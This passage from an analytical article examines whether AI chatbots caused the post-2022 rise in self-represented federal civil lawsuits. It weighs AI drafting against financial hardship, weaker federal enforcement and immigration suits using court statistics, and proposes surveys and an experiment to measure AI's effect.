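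In the model, more expensive lawyers could also raise the pro se share by the same amount as better chatbots. If *V* stayed the same and the price rose by *a*, the new pro se share would again be *F*(*p* + *a*). Higher prices alone would make some people give up on suing, but total filings in FY2025 were 14.4% above their average before ChatGPT. Better chatbots could explain that increase, but so could a rise in the number of disputes.

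The study also found that about 63% of simple cases were of types for which the federal courts publish a national fill-in complaint form, compared with none of the complex ones. Requests for a judge to review an earlier decision, such as a refusal of disability benefits, made up 30% of complex cases and 6% of simple ones. These differences support the idea that simple cases involve more standard paperwork. But the courts presumably wrote forms for the types of cases that people already brought without a lawyer, so the forms aren't independent evidence.

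Cohen-Sasson's results don't depend on the simple/complex split. The share of cases with a pro se plaintiff rose by 8.3 percentage points in "other statutory" cases, 7.4 in civil rights and 7.2 in real property, but by only 0.1 in intellectual property. The share in "other statutory" cases started at 11.2%, so a high starting point doesn't explain the rise. One would expect a near-zero change in intellectual property if chatbots can't replace a specialist lawyer.

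Cohen-Sasson also checked whether the rise came from a changing mix of courts and case types. With both held constant, the odds that a case had a pro se plaintiff were still 1.36 times as high after ChatGPT's release as before it. Applying that ratio to the earlier share of 11.3% gives about 14.8%, compared with the actual 16.9%. By this rough conversion, the changing mix accounts for about two points of the 5.6-point rise. Some of that could also be an effect of AI, if chatbots led people to bring more civil rights cases.

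### A rise in nearly every state

A local cause, such as one court opening a self-help centre, would raise filings in only a few places. Shah and Levy compared each state's pro se filings in FY2025 with its highest year from FY2005 to FY2022. Filings in FY2025 were above that earlier peak in all but six states.

The paper's figures for individual districts vary more. The median district was about 33% above its earlier peak, but 25 of the 90 listed were below their earlier peak or less than 10% above it. The list appears to swap Alaska and Arizona. Its figures work out to 606 pro se cases in Alaska and 127 in Arizona, while U.S. Courts' Table C-13 has 129 and 621.

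Such a wide spread is good evidence against a local cause, but it doesn't help distinguish AI from other national changes, such as a weaker economy or a new administration, which would also affect nearly every state.

A more useful test would be whether filings rose most where people used AI most. Cohen-Sasson's results allow a crude version of this test because they include the share of freely drafted pro se complaints flagged for AI-like writing in seven of the federal circuits (regional groups of courts). In the five circuits with the highest flagged shares, pro se filings in FY2025 were 47% above the sum of their districts' earlier peaks, compared with 23% in the two circuits with the lowest shares.

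That is the direction one would expect if AI were driving the rise, but the evidence is weak. The Tenth Circuit had the highest flagged share and the Sixth one of the lowest, yet filings in both were about 35% above the earlier peaks. The District of Columbia had by far the largest increase, at 112%. Many people sue the federal government there, so politics may have contributed.

### What happened in Vermont?

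Vermont is the clearest example of people telling each other to use AI to sue. It had about 45 pro se cases a year before 2022 and 1,121 in FY2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official carry out a duty. They wanted US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) to decide their applications for green cards and other benefits, and some had been waiting two years or more.

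Applicants shared instructions online for filing these suits in Vermont, where the court was small and handled cases quickly. The Reddit guide that Shah and Levy reproduce listed which officials to sue and told readers to have Microsoft Copilot draft the petition, then pay a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to check it. Anyone who followed the guide would count as pro se even though a lawyer had checked the petition.

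New civil cases in Vermont's federal court, including those with lawyers, rose from 502 in FY2023 to 1,382 in FY2024, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C. U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, Terminated, and Pending* (2025). But Vermont had little effect on the national figures. Without it, the pro se share in the Integrated Database would have been 16.61% instead of 17.09% in FY2024, and 19.55% instead of 19.92% in FY2025. Vermont accounted for only about 6% of the rise in the share since FY2022.

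U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts — Judicial Business 2024* attributes the increase, without mentioning AI, to Vermont being one of only two states with a centre that processes U visas, which are for crime victims who help the police. That helps explain why people sued there, but not why so many had no lawyer. The long delays gave people a reason to sue, and they could learn where and how from the guides. AI made the petition easy to draft, though a shared template might have worked nearly as well, since people were all asking for much the same thing.

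Vermont is also an awkward example for Shah and Levy's theory. Its petitions belong to a code in the complex group, where only 6.1% of cases were pro se before ChatGPT. A case type can evidently shift from lawyers to self-represented filers very quickly once somebody publishes instructions. But Cohen-Sasson found that the pro se plaintiff share in immigration cases fell by 3.7 points nationally. That is hard to reconcile with Shah and Levy's concluding remark that immigration was among the categories with the largest pro se increases.

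### Did financial hardship send people to court?

Georgetown Law's critique argues that the paper ignores the economy. US household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, credit card balances rose to $1.28 trillion, and more low-income borrowers fell behind on payments. According to the critique, people in debt get sued, and those who can't pay a $2,000 card bill can't afford a lawyer.

This mechanism would mainly produce defendants without lawyers, but the number of federal cases in which only the defendant was pro se fell by 16%. A lender suing over $2,000 would normally have to use state court, because the sum is far below the $75,000 that federal courts require in disputes under state law.

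But hardship can also lead people to sue without a lawyer, since someone who loses a job or a home may have a claim and no money to hire one. In FY2025, U.S. Courts counted 533,337 bankruptcy petitions by consumers and other non-business filers, 11% more than the year before, which is a sign of such distress. The pro se share also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, though more slowly, so hardship may well have some effect.

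Fee waivers suggest that the poorest plaintiffs weren't the main source of the increase. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of pro se cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, while the average number of pro se plaintiffs per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423. These figures imply that cases with a waiver grew by about 31% and cases without one by about 72%. Plaintiffs who paid the fee accounted for roughly three quarters of the increase. Many of them could still have been short of money, since someone who can pay the $405 court fee may not have thousands of dollars for a lawyer.

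According to the critique, simple and complex cases also involve different people. It cites an average salary of $256,000 for patent holders, who can afford lawyers in a downturn when a worker with a discrimination claim can't. This is a fair objection to treating the split as purely a measure of paperwork, but patent and securities suits made up only about 6% of the complex group. Disability benefit appeals and unpaid wage claims made up about 27%, and few of those plaintiffs are likely to be rich.

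The pro se share fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and rose by only 0.6 points in labour cases. If hardship were the main cause of the overall rise in self-representation, one might expect more plaintiffs in these cases to go without a lawyer too. Perhaps hardship matters less there because lawyers in these fields are easier to hire without paying upfront.

### Weaker federal enforcement

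Georgetown Law's other explanation is that federal agencies stopped suing on people's behalf after the change of administration in January 2025. By October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation and lost 70% of its attorneys. People the agencies might once have helped may have had to sue for themselves.

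Weaker enforcement is consistent with the timing and types of case in FY2025, when pro se filings rose fastest. Federal question cases, which rest on federal law and don't involve the government as a party, rose 12% that year. But pro se filings grew 41% between FY2022 and FY2024, before the administration took office. Weaker enforcement can't explain that growth, which was nearly half of the total increase since FY2022.

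Data on defendants also suggest that anger at the new administration was not the main cause, since it should have led to many more suits against the government itself. Filings with the United States as defendant rose by about 3,900 in FY2025, but nearly half of those were petitions by immigration detainees. Even if the remaining 2,000 or so were all pro se, they would make up only about a fifth of the 10,012 pro se cases added that year.

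### Immigration suits in 2025

Immigration enforcement is another possible cause, because suits by detained immigrants rose sharply in 2025. Most of that surge came too late to affect the study. TRAC's *Surge in Immigration Lawsuits Hits Record High in 2026* (2026) lists 105 habeas petitions in March 2025, 733 in September, when FY2025 ended, and 9,059 in March 2026. Attorneys also organised major campaigns to file these petitions, so many of them weren't pro se.

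Detainees' petitions aren't part of the 16.8%, but they count towards the simple group in the Integrated Database. Even if every detainee who petitioned in FY2025 had lacked a lawyer, removing these petitions would cut the simple group's eight-point rise by only about one point.

Other immigration suits, including those over delayed applications, probably fell. The courts received about 1,000 a month in FY2024, while TRAC's figures average about 730 a month from March to September 2025. Immigration suits therefore explain Vermont's surge but not the national increase in FY2025.

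### Comparing the explanations

The table compares the explanations with the main patterns in the data.

| Pattern | AI drafting | Financial hardship | Weaker enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pro se plaintiffs but not defendants | Fits | Fits only in part | Fits |
| Growth in FY2023 and FY2024 | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Fastest growth in FY2025 | Fits if people adopted AI gradually | Possible | Fits |
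| Increase in nearly every state | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Smaller share of fee waivers | Compatible | Fits poorly | Compatible |
| More docket entries per case | Fits | Not explained | Not explained |
| AI text in complaints | Fits | Not explained | Not explained |

AI fits more of these patterns than either rival does, partly because gradual adoption is compatible with almost any rise after 2022.

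The cause could also be something nobody has proposed. Shah and Levy say the recent increase "has no precedent in 25 years of administrative records", but those records don't go back far enough to include an earlier surge. Gough and Taylor Poppe's *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* describes a study of ten of the busiest district courts, where the pro se rate rose from 15% to 24% between FY1991 and FY1994. That rate may include prisoners, so it isn't directly comparable, but the rise suggests that self-representation can increase quickly without chatbots.

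Hardship and AI can also increase filings together. Suppose 1,000 people have a possible claim and 10% of them sue without a lawyer, for 100 cases. If hardship raises the number of people with claims to 1,300, there will be 130 cases. If AI instead raises the share who sue to 15%, there will be 150. If both happen, there will be 195, which is 15 more than the two separate increases would produce. Those 15 cases depend on both causes, so there is no single correct way to divide the rise between hardship and AI.

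### What AI text in a complaint can't show

The detector results make it much more plausible that AI contributed to the rise, because they show that people were using it to write complaints. But they don't show what those people would have done without it.

Three plaintiffs might each file a complaint written by ChatGPT. Without it, the first would have written her own complaint, the second would have hired a lawyer, and the third would not have sued. A detector would flag all three complaints, but only the third is an additional case for the courts. AI changed only the wording of the first and turned the second from a represented case into a pro se one.

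AI can also cause a lawsuit without leaving any text to detect, if a chatbot tells someone they have a claim and they write the complaint themselves.

Even a plaintiff's own account may not show whether AI caused the lawsuit. Nan Zhong, the Google manager whom about 80 lawyers and organisations turned away, called AI "a game changer". He clearly hadn't chosen a chatbot over a willing lawyer, but someone determined enough to ask so many for help might have sued without AI too.

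### New filers or people who would have hired a lawyer?

Shah and Levy distinguish entrants, who wouldn't otherwise have sued, from switchers, who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. They observe that the number of cases with lawyers didn't fall, so new cases with lawyers must have offset any lost to switching. We can't tell from this how much switching there was.

To see why, let *E* be the number of extra pro se cases from entrants and *S* the number from switchers. Let *G* be the number of represented cases that would have been added if nobody had switched. Comparing FY2025 with the average from before ChatGPT in Table C-13 gives

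*E* + *S* = 18,280

*G* − *S* = 12,890.

The two equations have three unknowns. If represented cases would have grown by 12,890 anyway, there were no switchers and all 18,280 extra pro se cases came from entrants. If they would have grown by 20,000, there were 7,110 switchers and 11,170 entrants. For switchers to account for the whole increase, represented cases would have had to grow by 31,170, or about 16%. Mass litigation has caused swings this large before.

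Cohen-Sasson's figures allow for slightly more switching from lawyers to self-representation. Represented cases fell by an average of 1,017 per quarter after ChatGPT's release, while cases with pro se plaintiffs rose by 2,271. If the entire fall came from people who switched, they would account for about 45% of the increase in pro se cases. But represented civil rights cases rose alongside pro se ones, and the fall in "other statutory" cases had begun before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson therefore found no clear evidence that AI was displacing lawyers.

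Flagged complaints came disproportionately from people who hadn't appeared earlier in Cohen-Sasson's collection. But these people could be either entrants or switchers, because someone suing for the first time might well have hired a lawyer if they had sued in 2019.

The government's case records can't establish whether AI caused the rise in self-represented filings. They record representation only at filing, so they don't show who started with a lawyer and continued alone, as Gough and Taylor Poppe point out. They also omit people who considered suing but decided against it.

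If researchers had the parties' full names, they could check whether more people who had a lawyer in an earlier lawsuit sued alone after 2022. Shah and Levy were preparing a new source of data on the parties when they wrote the paper. They also planned to track individual lawyers' caseloads, which could show whether lawyers who handle simple cases were losing clients. Neither source would cover people whose first contact with the courts came after ChatGPT's release.

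The most direct way to find out about those people is to ask them. Courts could give new pro se plaintiffs a short survey asking whether they used AI, whether they looked for a lawyer, what price they were quoted, and what they would have done without a chatbot. Answers to the last question would be guesses, but the others would be factual. Law firms' records of enquiries would provide a check, since widespread switching should reduce the number of people asking for a lawyer's help with the same kinds of claim.

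An experiment could measure AI's effect on the number of self-represented filings. A legal-aid organisation could randomly choose half of the people it has to turn away, offer them a legal-drafting chatbot and some training, and then check court records to see how many people in each group sued. Many people in the other group would use ordinary chatbots anyway, so the difference would show the effect of the extra help, not the full effect of AI. Because the organisation couldn't give these people a lawyer, the experiment would reveal more about entrants, who would not otherwise have sued, than about switchers, who would otherwise have used a lawyer.
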